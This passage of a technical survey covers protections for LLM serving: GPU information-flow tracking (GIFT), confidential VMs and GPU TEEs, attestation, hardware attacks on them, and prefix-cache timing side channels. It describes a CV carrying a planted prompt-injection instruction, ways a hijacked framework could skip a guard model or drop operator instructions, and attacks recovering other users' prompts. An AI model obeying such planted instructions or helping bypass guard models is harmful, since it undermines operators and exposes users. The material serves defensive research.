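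The monitor also blocks kernels from reading memory that has no owner, which protects data left over from earlier requests. Unlike KVGuard, GIFT keeps its checks and records outside the serving process, in a different virtual machine that an attacker would have to break into separately.

### Why segment labels are enough

Earlier tracking systems followed data through every instruction, marking a computed value as sensitive if any of its inputs was sensitive. *GPU Taint Tracking* (Hayes, Li and colleagues, 2017) presented the first such system for GPUs, which works by adding instructions to compiled kernels.

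Those instructions are slow because each one may have to calculate where a mark is stored and then fetch it from memory, which can take hundreds of cycles. Hayes and colleagues kept some marks in fast registers and skipped values that can't contain user data, such as thread numbers. These changes cut the slowdown by 87% on average, but the seven test kernels still took 3.0 times as long as normal on average and 5.7 times in the worst case. At the average slowdown, an operator would need about three times as many GPUs to do the same work.

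Language-model kernels allow a method with less overhead. One user's data normally fills a whole row of a matrix or a whole KV block, so a single label can cover thousands of numbers. Because the kernels also have few branches and their source code is usually available, developers can work out in advance which inputs reach which outputs.

Consider a kernel that adds a set of constants to each row of a matrix and replaces negative results with zero. Let *B* be the number of rows and *H* the number of values in each row. Tracking each of the seven relevant instructions for every value would take

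7 × *B* × *H* operations.

GIFT checks once that the constants are parameters, then reads one label and writes one label for each row, which takes

2 × *B* + 1 operations.

For Alice and Bob's two rows in OPT-13B, where each row has 5,120 values, that is 5 operations instead of 71,680.

Developers write the rules partly by hand. They first draw a graph of the flows they expect in a kernel, then translate the kernel from CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language for GPUs, into C++. The tool KLEE explores the C++ version's possible paths and checks that every flow in it appears in the graph. The finished rule also checks the shapes of the kernel's inputs and rejects inputs that overlap unexpectedly. Shi and colleagues wrote rules for 29 families of kernels, and different models and frameworks can share them.

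### Keeping the records in step with the GPU

The monitor updates the labels on the CPU while the GPU is still working on earlier kernels, so the labels can be several steps ahead of the data. This is safe within a single queue of kernels because the CPU processes the rules in the same order as the GPU runs the kernels. When data leaves the GPU, the monitor waits for the copy to finish before encrypting it.

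Frameworks often use several queues, called *streams*, at once. One stream might compute attention from Alice's block while another overwrites the block with Bob's data. The monitor would label the result as Alice's even though it contained Bob's text. To prevent this, the monitor records which kernels last read and wrote each segment. If a kernel reads a segment, the monitor launches it only if any kernel writing to that segment on another stream has finished. It applies similar restrictions to kernels that write.

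The attention rule needs the block table, and fetching it from GPU memory would force the CPU to wait for earlier kernels. The monitor keeps its own copy instead, which raised throughput by 50% in one test. When KV blocks don't fit on the GPU, the monitor stores them in its own main memory, so it doesn't have to encrypt them for storage in the framework's memory. Storing them there reduced the throughput loss relative to the unprotected system from 11% to 1.9% in the same test setup.

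### Throughput and latency

Shi and colleagues tested GIFT on vLLM and on DistServe, a framework that can run prefill and decoding on separate GPUs. They used Qwen 2.5 models with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on vLLM, and OPT models with 13, 30 and 66 billion on DistServe. The workloads were ChatGPT conversations, programming tasks and long documents to summarise.

They also built GIFT-CC, which runs the monitor in a confidential virtual machine and uses a GPU with matching protection, so the host's operating system and hypervisor don't have to be trusted. They tested this version on a single H100, which was too small for the two largest models. The table gives the highest throughput losses.

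| System | Loss compared with the unprotected framework | Loss compared with the framework inside a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| GIFT on DistServe | 2.3% | Not tested |
| GIFT on vLLM | 4.1% | Not tested |
| GIFT-CC on DistServe | 6.7% | 2.4% |
| GIFT-CC on vLLM | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| GIFT-CC with speculative decoding | 10.7% | 2.1% |

In *speculative decoding*, a method that uses less compute proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. The 10.7% loss comes mostly from the protected connection between CPU and GPU, since running the same framework in a TEE without GIFT's tracking was only slightly faster. GIFT and GIFT-CC ran on different machines, so the table doesn't show that adding a TEE made vLLM faster.

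Shi and colleagues measured latency as the time to the first token and the time for each later token. Under the same limits on these times, GIFT could handle up to 5% fewer requests per second than the unprotected framework, and GIFT-CC up to 7% fewer. Tracking used at most 1.24 extra CPU cores and 130 MB of memory.

Small models leave less GPU time to overlap with the tracking. The time to check an attention kernel depends on the number of KV blocks, not the size of the model. In one test, the check took longer than the kernel once the kernel's parameter size fell below 2,048. That size depends on the width of the model's layers and how many GPUs share them. Using more CPU threads for the checks might help, but Shi and colleagues leave that to future work.

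### How far the rules can be trusted

The case for GIFT's security rests mainly on reasoning about the design. A mistake in translating a kernel into C++ could cause KLEE to miss a flow, and the monitor would then apply the wrong rule every time the kernel ran. If developers have no source code for a kernel, they must infer its rule from samples of its inputs and outputs. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss some flows.

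GIFT required changing fewer than 120 lines in each framework, and developers can revise the CPU code without rewriting the rules. But a new kernel with a different data flow can't run until someone writes a rule for it.

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few selected groups of weights, could be harder to support. Their kernels may reorder rows according to routing choices made on the GPU, so the monitor might have to wait for those choices before updating the labels. Shi and colleagues don't cover this case or explain how users could share a cached system prompt. The prompt couldn't have a single owner, because Alice's and Bob's requests both need to read it. The monitor could label the cached blocks as public, as it does with weights, but it would first have to check that they came only from the operator's text.

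The trusted computing base is much larger than the monitor's 5,600 lines. For GIFT-CC, it includes a reduced Linux kernel of about one million lines, NVIDIA's 1.4-million-line driver, and the CUDA runtime, whose size isn't public. Shi and colleagues argue that CUDA has a good record, with no public CVEs in the past decade. The driver is a reason for caution, however, because GPUBreach used unchecked values in it to gain control of the host.

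GIFT makes attacks like GPUBreach harder to start. Tenants can't run their own kernels on the monitor's GPUs, and a hijacked framework can launch only registered ones, so neither could launch a purpose-built Rowhammer kernel. But if a bit in the GPU's block table flipped anyway, the monitor would probably miss the change, because it checks its own copy of the table. The GPU could then read Bob's block while the monitor recorded the result as Alice's.

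### What a hijacked framework can still change

GIFT's threat model excludes side channels and denial of service. An attacker who controls the framework can still count the tokens in a prompt and its answer because each token has its own ciphertext. The attacker can also stop forwarding requests.

The exclusion of answer integrity matters more for safety-relevant state. GIFT's design seems to leave several ways to alter an answer, though Shi and colleagues didn't test them. A framework that can split and join encrypted token sequences can also leave tokens out or change their order. If the operator's instructions are in the same sequence as the user's message, an attacker who could work out which tokens to remove could drop some of those instructions without decrypting anything.

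The attacker could also change which weights a kernel uses. All weights have the same parameter label, so a rule that checks only labels and shapes would accept the matrix from layer 3 in place of the one from layer 4. That swap would probably ruin the answer, so it would be more useful to skip the guard model or change how the framework responds to its result. None of these attacks would send one user's data to another, so they would not break GIFT's ownership rule.

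Overwriting the weights with a kernel's output should be harder. The monitor would label the overwritten segment as belonging to the user whose data the kernel had processed, and would refuse the next launch that needed a parameter there, so the service would stop rather than run an altered model. This wouldn't help if someone had changed the weights before the monitor loaded them.

### Labels that record trust instead of ownership

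GIFT's labels can't distinguish an instruction that Alice wrote from one in a web page she asked the model to summarise, because both belong to Alice's request. To do so, the labels would have to record whether the data is trusted.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes the simplest version, with a label T for trusted data and U for untrusted data. A result is T only if all its sources are T. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) gives the example of a program that combines a trusted file of clinical data with an untrusted medical file. The combined file is untrusted.

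GIFT blocks operations that combine data with different labels. If it applied this rule to trust labels, it would block the first attention step that used both the operator's instructions and the web page, and the model could never process the page. A trust-tracking system has to allow this mixing and lower the trust label of the result.

The two kinds of label can work together. *APPA* (2026), a system for controlling AI agents, gives each piece of data a set of permitted readers *R* and a trust level *t*. Combining two pieces produces the label

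(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, min(*t*₁, *t*₂)),

so only people allowed to read both sources may read the result, which has the lower of the two trust levels. If Alice's private question is trusted and the web page is untrusted, an answer based on both is readable by Alice and untrusted. An answer that mixed Alice's and Bob's private data would have no permitted readers at all, which has much the same effect as GIFT's refusal.

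Low trust spreads quickly. Each new token can depend on all the earlier ones, so every token the model writes after reading the web page would be labeled U. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (2015) calls the general problem *label creep*, in which labels become so restrictive that a program can no longer do anything useful. Removing the label once the model has summarized the text would be unsafe. *SPA* (2026) therefore keeps the summary of an untrusted email untrusted, so that an attacker can't use the model to turn hostile text into trusted data.

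Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this with *GIF*, a separate system despite its name, which measures how strongly each part of a prompt affects the output. In their example, a job applicant's CV contains an instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The planted instruction had a measured influence of 82 bits on the recommendation, compared with 27 for the operator's hiring criteria. The measure is based on small changes around one prompt, so it can help a program decide whether to intervene but can't guarantee that text with a low score had no effect.

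Trust labels could still give firm protection to stored data. Most language models process tokens in order, so the cached keys and values of a system prompt at the start don't depend on a web page that comes later, and they can keep the label T after the model reads the page. A monitor like GIFT's could then refuse any kernel launch that would write untrusted data over that cache or the weights. The answer would remain untrusted. If it contained a request to send an email, the program that authorises tools could use the label to block the request or ask Alice first.

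## Protected environments that span the CPU and the accelerator

Most of the mechanisms described so far depend on an uncompromised operating system or hypervisor, so they fail against a hostile host administrator. Confidential virtual machines are designed to protect against such an administrator, and since NVIDIA's Hopper generation they can include a GPU.

### How the processor keeps the host out

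The first layer of protection is encryption. The processor gives each confidential virtual machine its own temporary key, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. A circuit in the memory controller uses this key to encrypt data on its way to the memory chips and decrypt it on the way back. Software inside the virtual machine works with unencrypted data, while a hypervisor that reads that memory gets ciphertext at best.

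Encryption hides data but doesn't stop the hypervisor from rearranging it. Suppose a guest keeps its tool-permission table in guest page 100, which the hypervisor has mapped to physical page 500. An older copy, which still allows a dangerous tool, is in guest page 101, mapped to physical page 501. If the hypervisor remaps guest page 100 to physical page 501, the processor decrypts the old copy correctly and the guest uses it as the current table.

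AMD's SEV-SNP prevents this with a *reverse map table*, which has an entry for every 4 KB page of physical memory. Each entry records which virtual machine owns the page and the page's number within that machine. After the page tables translate an address, the processor checks the result against this entry. In the example, the entry for physical page 501 lists guest page 101, so an access through guest page 100 causes a fault. The processor also blocks the hypervisor from writing to a page that a guest owns.

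The hypervisor still has to allocate memory, so it can change a page's owner with a special instruction. That instruction clears a flag in the page's table entry, and only the guest can set the flag again. If the guest accepts each page only once, the hypervisor can't replace one page with another undetected. At 16 bytes per entry, the table takes up about 0.4% of memory.

Intel's TDX relies more on software. A module signed by Intel runs in a special processor mode, maintains the guest's private page mappings, and records which guest owns each page. The hypervisor has to go through this module to change either.

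Arm's design uses a *granule protection table*, which assigns each physical page to one of four "worlds". Confidential virtual machines, which Arm calls realms, share one of these worlds. The table therefore keeps the ordinary operating system out of all realms, but a separate trusted program has to keep the realms apart. A bug in that program could expose one customer's realm to another even if every table entry were correct.

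Devices are untrusted by default. A GPU or network card can use DMA only on pages the guest has marked as shared, according to NVIDIA's technical overview, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

### Attestation before the keys are released

The host loads the virtual machine's software, so it could load an altered version. Attestation lets the customer detect this. The processor computes a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents, called a *measurement*, and signs it. The customer withholds the key to the encrypted weights until someone has checked the signature and confirmed that the measurement matches the expected value.

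NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how this works for a model on someone else's servers:

1. An agent inside the virtual machine contacts an outside key server and asks for the model's decryption key.
2. The agent collects signed reports from the CPU and GPU and sends them to the key server.
3. The key server forwards the reports to an attestation service, which compares them with known-good measurements. It can ask Intel or NVIDIA to check the parts specific to their hardware.
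4. If everything matches, the key server issues a token, which the agent exchanges for the key.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the model in its protected memory.

The GPU's report depends on a unique key that NVIDIA burns into the chip during manufacture. A chain of five certificates links the report to NVIDIA's root certificate. The checking program uses its own copy of the root certificate because a tampered driver could supply a false one. It also queries NVIDIA for any revoked certificates in the chain. The report has room for 64 measurements of firmware and settings, which the program compares with lists that NVIDIA publishes for its driver and firmware versions.

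Attestation protects safety-relevant state only if the measurement covers it. If a guard model is part of the measured image, changing one weight changes the hash, and the key server does not release the key. If the framework downloads the guard model after starting, changing a weight does not affect the hash, so the measured code has to check the download itself. The same applies to a system prompt that an operator keeps in a database. Someone who controls the build system or the list of expected values could also approve an altered image.

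The check normally happens once, at start-up. If an attacker takes over the serving framework an hour later, the original report remains valid.

### Extending the boundary to an NVIDIA GPU

A protected GPU must verify that its firmware is genuine before accepting secrets. On Hopper, a small security processor starts first and verifies NVIDIA's signature on the firmware for the management processor, the component whose messages GPUBreach abused. The management processor and the driver in the virtual machine then agree on a shared secret and use it to derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues list 44 of these keys on an H100.

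The GPU sets aside most of its memory as a *compute protected region*. A firewall stops the host from accessing this region and hides most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading all 4.2 million register positions that an H100 exposes to the host. With protection on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values. NVIDIA has not published what most registers do, so outsiders can't easily judge whether those values matter.

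Because the GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, data passes through a shared area called a *bounce buffer*. To send a prompt, the driver encrypts the tokens, adds an authentication tag and puts the result in the buffer. The GPU's copy engine fetches it by DMA, checks the tag and decrypts the tokens into the protected region. If the host changes the ciphertext, the tag no longer matches. Both sides also count messages and use the count in the encryption, so the host can't replay an old message.

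GPU code and the commands that launch it need the same protection. Otherwise, the host could leave the weights alone and substitute a different kernel. Gu and colleagues could only infer how NVIDIA protects these launches, since the relevant software is closed. They could examine several other paths and found that the encryption was incomplete:

- The contents of driver commands are encrypted, but the queue's headers are not. A hostile host could alter the read and write positions, which might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands.
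- When the driver tells the GPU to erase memory, the command carries a signature but the signal that reports completion does not. The host could therefore tamper with that signal.

Both findings weaken the claim that the host can't interfere with execution, though neither demonstrates a way to alter a model's answer. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommend encrypting the exposed data.

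### What Hopper leaves unencrypted and what Blackwell adds

A large model may need several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between them. For this case, Hopper offers a mode called Protected PCIe, in which eight GPUs and four switches belong to one confidential virtual machine. The NVIDIA (2025) release notes state that this mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not traffic over NVLink. According to NVIDIA, leaving NVLink traffic unencrypted improved performance.

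Data sent over NVLink derives from users' prompts, so someone who tapped the connection could learn something about those prompts or change the computation. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could expose this data, but adds that equipment for decoding NVLink may be hard to obtain because the technology is proprietary. That would make the attack harder, but it isn't cryptographic protection.

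Blackwell encrypts NVLink and allows up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur described this mode in August 2025, but according to NVIDIA's release notes from the same month, the B200 was still limited to one GPU per virtual machine. The software evidently gained multi-GPU support later, because Asad and Grunseid tested eight B200s together in 2026.

| Traffic or memory | Hopper, one GPU | Hopper, eight GPUs | Blackwell B200, up to eight GPUs |
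|---|---|---|---|
| Between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Between GPUs over NVLink | None | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| Host access to the protected GPU memory | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

An H100's memory chips hold code and data unencrypted, but they sit in the same package as the processor, where attaching a probe is difficult. The NVIDIA release notes list encrypted video memory only for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, whose memory chips are outside the package. The claim that confidential GPUs keep data encrypted at all times is therefore too broad.

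Protected mode also restricts how operators can use the GPU. Each GPU belongs to a single virtual machine, and in the August 2025 release NVIDIA did not support MPS, the service that runs several processes' kernels at once. GPUBreach needs an attacker's code on the same GPU, which these restrictions prevent unless that code is already inside the virtual machine. Network cards can't access GPU memory directly, so a deployment that moves KV cache between machines has to send it through the CPUs and encrypt it on the way.

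The bounce buffer may eventually disappear. Blackwell supports the TDISP standard, which lets a trusted device access a confidential virtual machine's memory over an encrypted link. TDISP also needs compatible CPUs and software, and Gu and colleagues note that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still used bounce buffers. For the next generation, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection for a whole rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72.

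### The cost on Blackwell

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so they have a commercial interest in reporting low overhead. Their measurements are still informative because they ran each workload on the same server with protection on and off, and they also published the unfavourable results.

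| Workload | GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model, long answers | 8 | About 3% |
| The same model and workload | 4 | About 1.5% |
| Serving a 72-billion-parameter model with patched SGLang | 1 | About 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
| Serving an 8-billion-parameter model with unpatched SGLang | 1 | 34% to 39% |
| Training in BF16 | 8 | 10% to 13% |
| Training a dense model in FP8, a smaller number format | 8 | 24% |

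The serving figures are losses in throughput, and the training figures are increases in time per step. The 34% to 39% loss occurred on one GPU, so the table doesn't show how much throughput an unpatched framework would lose on eight GPUs.

The protected GPU runs matrix multiplications at almost normal speed, so the model's arithmetic accounts for very little of the slowdown. But the CPU takes longer to launch each kernel because the command has to go through an encrypted channel. A launch took 15.7 microseconds with protection, compared with 3.45 without it.

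Asad and Grunseid used a small test program to see how this adds up. It imitates one decoding step of a language model and launches about 181 kernels, so the expected cost is

181 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds.

In the test, the step took 2.6 milliseconds without protection and 6.4 with it. Launches therefore account for about 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds added, or 60%. The paper doesn't break down the rest, although it models the whole increase as the number of launches times 12 microseconds. The model was more accurate for a real vLLM run with about 185 launches per step, where it predicts an increase of 2.2 milliseconds per step and the measured increase was 2.3.

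Issuing fewer launch commands reduces this overhead. A *CUDA graph* records a sequence of kernels so that the CPU can start all of them with one command. With the whole step in one graph, protection added only 4% overhead. Real frameworks often have to split the step into several graphs, so some of the overhead remains.

Unpatched SGLang lost time for another reason. It normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts the next step, but in protected mode it has to wait for that copy, which leaves the GPU idle. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread restored the overlap and removed nearly all of the loss.

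With several GPUs, NVLink encryption adds overhead that software can't remove. It reduced bandwidth by 10% to 18%, depending on the type of transfer, and made small writes between GPUs take about four times as long. That is somewhat worse than the near-full speed promised in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. The GPUs exchange the most data during prefill, so the performance loss is greatest for short answers. On eight GPUs, it was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048.

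Single runs in these tests varied by about two percentage points. The 3% figure is more reliable because it comes from two sessions of five runs each, which gave 2.8% and 3.6%.

On eight-GPU Blackwell Ultra hardware with patched software, NVIDIA measured throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5% for a model with 397 billion parameters. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found larger losses for two models on an older H100 in Google's cloud. It reports gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% relative to the slower, protected speed. Relative to normal speed, the baseline used in the other studies, the losses are 15% and 17.5%. An operator who simply switches protection on should probably plan for losses of that size until tests show otherwise.

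### Phones and other accelerators

A company that ships its model inside a phone app wants to protect the weights from attackers, who are often the phones' owners and may control the operating system. Arm TrustZone, which most phones have, divides the processor into a normal world that runs Android or a similar operating system and a secure world that runs a small trusted one. The hardware prevents software in the normal world from accessing the secure world's memory.

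*TZ-LLM* (2025) runs a language model in the secure world, which raises two difficulties. The first is that permanently reserving several gigabytes for the model would leave too little memory for other apps, but loading and decrypting all the weights for each request makes the user wait. Because a language model's layers run in a fixed order, TZ-LLM allocates memory for later layers, loads them from storage and decrypts them while the processor computes an earlier one.

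The second difficulty is the *neural processing unit* (NPU), the phone's accelerator for neural networks, which apps in both worlds need. Putting a full NPU driver in the secure world would add a lot of code to the trusted computing base, so TZ-LLM leaves most of the driver in the normal world, where it handles tasks such as power and scheduling. A minimal driver in the secure world launches the protected computations. On a development board with a Rockchip processor, TZ-LLM cut the time to the first token by up to 90.9% compared with a simple TrustZone version. This figure doesn't measure how much slower the protected model is than one running normally.

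*sNPU* (2024) changes the NPU's hardware instead. An NPU keeps intermediate results in a fast on-chip memory called a scratchpad, where a later program could read data left by an earlier one, much as in LeftoverLocals. sNPU labels scratchpad data as secure or normal and checks the label on access. It also checks the NPU's requests to main memory and the routes between its cores. In a prototype on a programmable chip, these checks added almost no running time and less than 5% to the hardware. Makers of commercial NPUs would have to produce new chips to adopt the design.

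### How the boundary has been broken

Attackers have defeated confidential virtual machines through software, firmware and physical access. The four attacks below target the CPU side, but a protected GPU depends on the virtual machine that controls it.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Systems affected | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked (2026) | Control of the host's boot firmware and hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP | Firmware update |
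| EntrySign (2025) | Administrator rights on the host | AMD SEV-SNP | Microcode and firmware updates |
| Battering RAM (2025) | A device between the CPU and DDR4 memory | AMD SEV-SNP, Intel SGX | No software fix |
| TEE.fail (2025) | A probe on DDR5 memory and control of the host's kernel | AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and SGX | No software fix |

Intel SGX is an older TEE that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine.

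*Fabricked*, by researchers at ETH Zurich, describes an attack that needs no physical access. AMD processors send memory traffic through an internal network whose routes the boot firmware configures. The firmware is supposed to lock this configuration, but SEV-SNP treats the firmware as untrusted, so a hostile host can leave it unlocked. When AMD's secure coprocessor later sets up the reverse map table, the host diverts its writes. The initialisation appears to succeed, but the real table still holds entries that suit the attacker. Checks against the table work as designed, but because they use these entries, they let the hypervisor read and write the guest's memory.

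AMD released firmware updates against Fabricked. A customer can't install them on a cloud provider's server, but the attestation report includes firmware version numbers, so the customer's key server should reject machines with old versions. Otherwise, a hostile provider could decline to update.

Attacks on signed firmware also undermine attestation, which assumes that the firmware is genuine. In *EntrySign*, Google researchers found that AMD processors used an unsuitable hash function to check signatures on *microcode*, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. Someone with administrator rights could load microcode that AMD had never signed and change what the processor's instructions did. AMD fixed the check and added a way for customers to confirm through attestation that a machine has the fix. A similar flaw in a GPU's signature checks would let an attacker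 replace the firmware that manages the protected region.

Physical attacks exploit the way these processors encrypt memory. To keep memory fast, the processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, and they don't store a counter that would show whether the data is current. *Battering RAM* uses a circuit board costing about $50 that sits between the processor and a memory module. The board behaves normally during start-up, when the processor checks the memory for tampering. Later it redirects some addresses, which lets the attacker capture old ciphertext and put it back. On SEV-SNP, this let a virtual machine with a backdoor pass attestation.

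*TEE.fail* works on the newer DDR5 memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. It records encrypted traffic and looks for repeated ciphertexts, which reveal when the same value has returned to the same address. The researchers watched the processor create signatures and recovered the secret attestation keys of Intel machines. An attacker with such a key can sign a false report for an unprotected machine. A key server that accepted the report would release the model's weights. The researchers also combined forged CPU reports with genuine GPU reports, which defeats GPU attestation without attacking the GPU.

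Intel and AMD say they don't promise that their products will stop these physical attacks. That is hard to reconcile with how the technology is sold for GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against devices attached to main memory among the goals of NVIDIA's confidential computing, and both attacks use such a device. For now, operators who worry about physical access have to rely on locks, guards and their choice of data centre. Current servers therefore don't meet RAND's top two security levels, which require resistance to such attacks.

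Other attacks leave the encryption and the tables intact and watch how a guest uses memory, as TDXRay does with Intel's TDX.

### When the attacker is already inside

A confidential virtual machine protects everything inside it from the host, but it does not protect the programs inside it from each other. An attacker could exploit the image flaw in vLLM, CVE-2026-22778, just as well in a confidential virtual machine, because vLLM would decode the malicious image inside the protected memory. The processor would then decrypt data for the attacker's code as it does for any other code there.

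NVIDIA lists application vulnerabilities among the risks that its architecture doesn't cover. Protection can make an intrusion through such a vulnerability harder to notice, because the host's monitoring tools can no longer inspect the inside of the virtual machine. Operators therefore need a second boundary inside the protected environment.

SEV-SNP includes hardware for this, called *virtual machine privilege levels*. They run from 0, the most privileged, to 3, and the reverse map table stores separate permissions for each level. An operator could run a small program that authorises tool calls at level 0 and put the serving framework and its operating system at level 2. The level 0 program would make the page with the tool-permission table read-only for level 2. If a hijacked framework took over the operating system's kernel, it could rewrite its own page tables, but a write to the permission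 table would still cause a fault. Protection keys and LatticeBox can't protect the table in this case because both depend on an uncompromised kernel.

Switching between the levels involves the hypervisor, so a call to the authorising program is much slower than an ordinary function call. The delay matters little for a check on each tool call but would matter for a check on every kernel launch. The levels are also ranked, with code at level 0 able to access everything below it, so they don't suit two components that distrust each other, such as one company's model and another company's private data. Intel's TDX has a similar feature that lets one confidential virtual machine contain up to three smaller ones.

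*Tyche*, a research system from EPFL, drops the fixed ranking. A small monitor runs beneath the operating system and controls access to memory, processor cores and devices. Any program, including one already inside a domain, can ask the monitor to create a new domain and can give that domain some of its own memory, either shared or exclusively. The program can no longer read memory it has given away exclusively. A serving framework could put its image decoder in a domain that can reach only the image and an output buffer, and run the guard model in a domain that the framework itself can't access.

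Tyche's monitor also produces attestation reports that list which memory a domain shares and which it holds alone, so a customer can check the boundaries between components as well as the software that was loaded. However, everyone has to trust the monitor. Tyche also enforces these boundaries with existing hardware such as page tables, so it doesn't by itself protect against someone who probes the memory chips.

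None of these divisions automatically extends to the GPU. Privilege levels and Tyche's domains restrict access to main memory, but any component that controls the GPU driver can launch kernels that read all the weights and every user's KV cache. To prevent this, an operator would have to separate the driver from the framework and check each kernel launch, as GIFT-CC does.

*Confidential Inference Systems*, by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes a design that relies mainly on limiting what goes inside the trusted execution environment (TEE). Weights and users' messages stay encrypted until they reach a TEE, and a key service releases the decryption keys only after attestation. The software inside the TEE should be small and come from a build process that outsiders can't tamper with. Networking, billing and other services that don't need readable prompts can stay outside, so a flaw in them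 exposes only ciphertext.

The design covers accelerators with and without a protected mode. If the accelerator has one, the CPU's TEE checks its attestation report and sends it encrypted data. If it doesn't, a TEE on the CPU decrypts the data and passes it to an accelerator reserved for that TEE's use. The second arrangement works with more hardware but offers weaker protection, because unencrypted weights and prompts travel to the accelerator and are stored in its memory. The operator has to keep the host and anyone with a probe away from both the connection and the memory.

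Either way, the code that parses prompts and runs the model has to be inside the protected environment, because it needs readable data. If that code is vLLM, the trusted computing base is still very large. An operator can shrink it by moving image decoding into a separate compartment and removing features that the service doesn't use. The operator can then put the authorising program and the tool-permission table behind a further boundary, so that an attacker who exploits a flaw in the remaining code doesn't also gain control of the checks.

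## Leaks through timing and page-access patterns

Encryption, page permissions and ownership checks stop direct reads of protected memory, but an attacker can still learn something about the contents by timing the system's answers or watching which pages a program uses. These side channels don't let the attacker change anything, so they threaten the confidentiality of users' conversations and secret system prompts but not the integrity of safety-relevant state. Makers of confidential virtual machines generally exclude leaks through shared processor caches from their threat models.

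### Response times and the prefix cache

When prefix caching finds a match, the serving framework skips most of the prefill phase, so the answer starts sooner. If tenants share the cache, a tenant can tell from the delay before the first token whether someone recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured this delay for a prefix of 2,119 tokens, using Qwen 2.5 7B on vLLM and an A100 GPU. It was 149.6 milliseconds when nothing was in the cache and 32.8 when the whole prefix was. If prefill time grows evenly with the number of uncached tokens *u*, each one adds (149.6 − 32.8) / 2,119 ≈ 0.055 milliseconds, and the delay is

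32.8 + 0.055 × *u* milliseconds.

Suppose an attacker has a draft contract of 2,119 tokens and wants to know whether a rival has put it through the same service. The attacker sends the contract once and times the answer:

- After about 33 milliseconds, someone has recently sent the same text.
- After about 150 milliseconds, nobody has, or the framework has already discarded the cached copy.
- After about 61 milliseconds, someone has sent a version that matches for the first 1,600 tokens, which leaves 519 to compute.

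The attacker's own request also enters the cache, so repeating it would give a fast answer whatever the rival had done.

Recovering unknown text is much harder than confirming a guess. By default, vLLM counts a block as cached only if all 16 of its tokens match, and a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens allows 152,000¹⁶, or about 10⁸³, possible blocks. But many applications put users' details into a fixed template. If the attacker knows the template and the only unknown is an eight-digit account number, checking one particular number takes a single request, while finding the number means searching up to 10⁸ possibilities, or as few as 10,000 if the attacker also knows which branch issued it.

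### Attacks on shared prefixes

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) described a search that recovers cached text token by token, and similar attacks on semantic caches. *I Know What You Asked* (NDSS 2025) introduced PromptPeek, an attack in which the attacker tries possible continuations and looks for signs of a cache hit. According to Addagada, the attack worked against SGLang, whose cache can match prefixes more finely than vLLM's, which uses 16-token blocks.

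*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the PromptPeek attack had average success rates of 99% for recovering a user's input, 98% for a prompt template and 95% for a whole prompt. The attack needed 148 to 306 requests per token. A 100-token prompt would take about 15,000 to 31,000 requests, so strict request limits on each account would slow the attacker considerably.

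The order of answers can reveal a cache hit even when the difference in time is tiny. SGLang can serve the requests with the longest cached prefix first, so an attacker can send many guesses together and see which answer comes back first. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) tested one attack based on response time and another based on response order against three undefended models. The timing attack recovered 92.4% of its targets on a 14-billion-parameter model but only 6.2% on a 1.8-billion-parameter model. The order attack recovered 67.6% to 81.8% across all three. These rates are probably higher than an attacker would achieve in practice, because the test server processed one request at a time and cached single tokens.

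*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that the difference in response time grows with the length of the shared prefix and the size of the model. A faster GPU reduces the difference, and queueing on a busy server can hide it completely. Shared batching can also let one model's workload measurably affect another's computation.

### Reused text outside a shared prefix

Prefix caching neither saves time nor leaks information when two prompts differ from the first token. This often happens in *retrieval-augmented generation*, where an application looks up documents and adds them to the prompt after its own private instructions. *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a prefix attack on a 300-token document with Llama 2 7B. A correct guess saved 17.68 milliseconds when the attacker also knew the private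 instructions, but only 0.06 milliseconds, too little to detect, when the attacker didn't.

Some newer systems, such as LMCache, can reuse pieces of a document wherever they appear in a prompt. They load chunks of a fixed size from the cache and recompute any tokens left over at the boundary. With 256-token chunks, hidden text of 300 tokens leaves 44 tokens to recompute, while 310 tokens leaves 54 and takes slightly longer.

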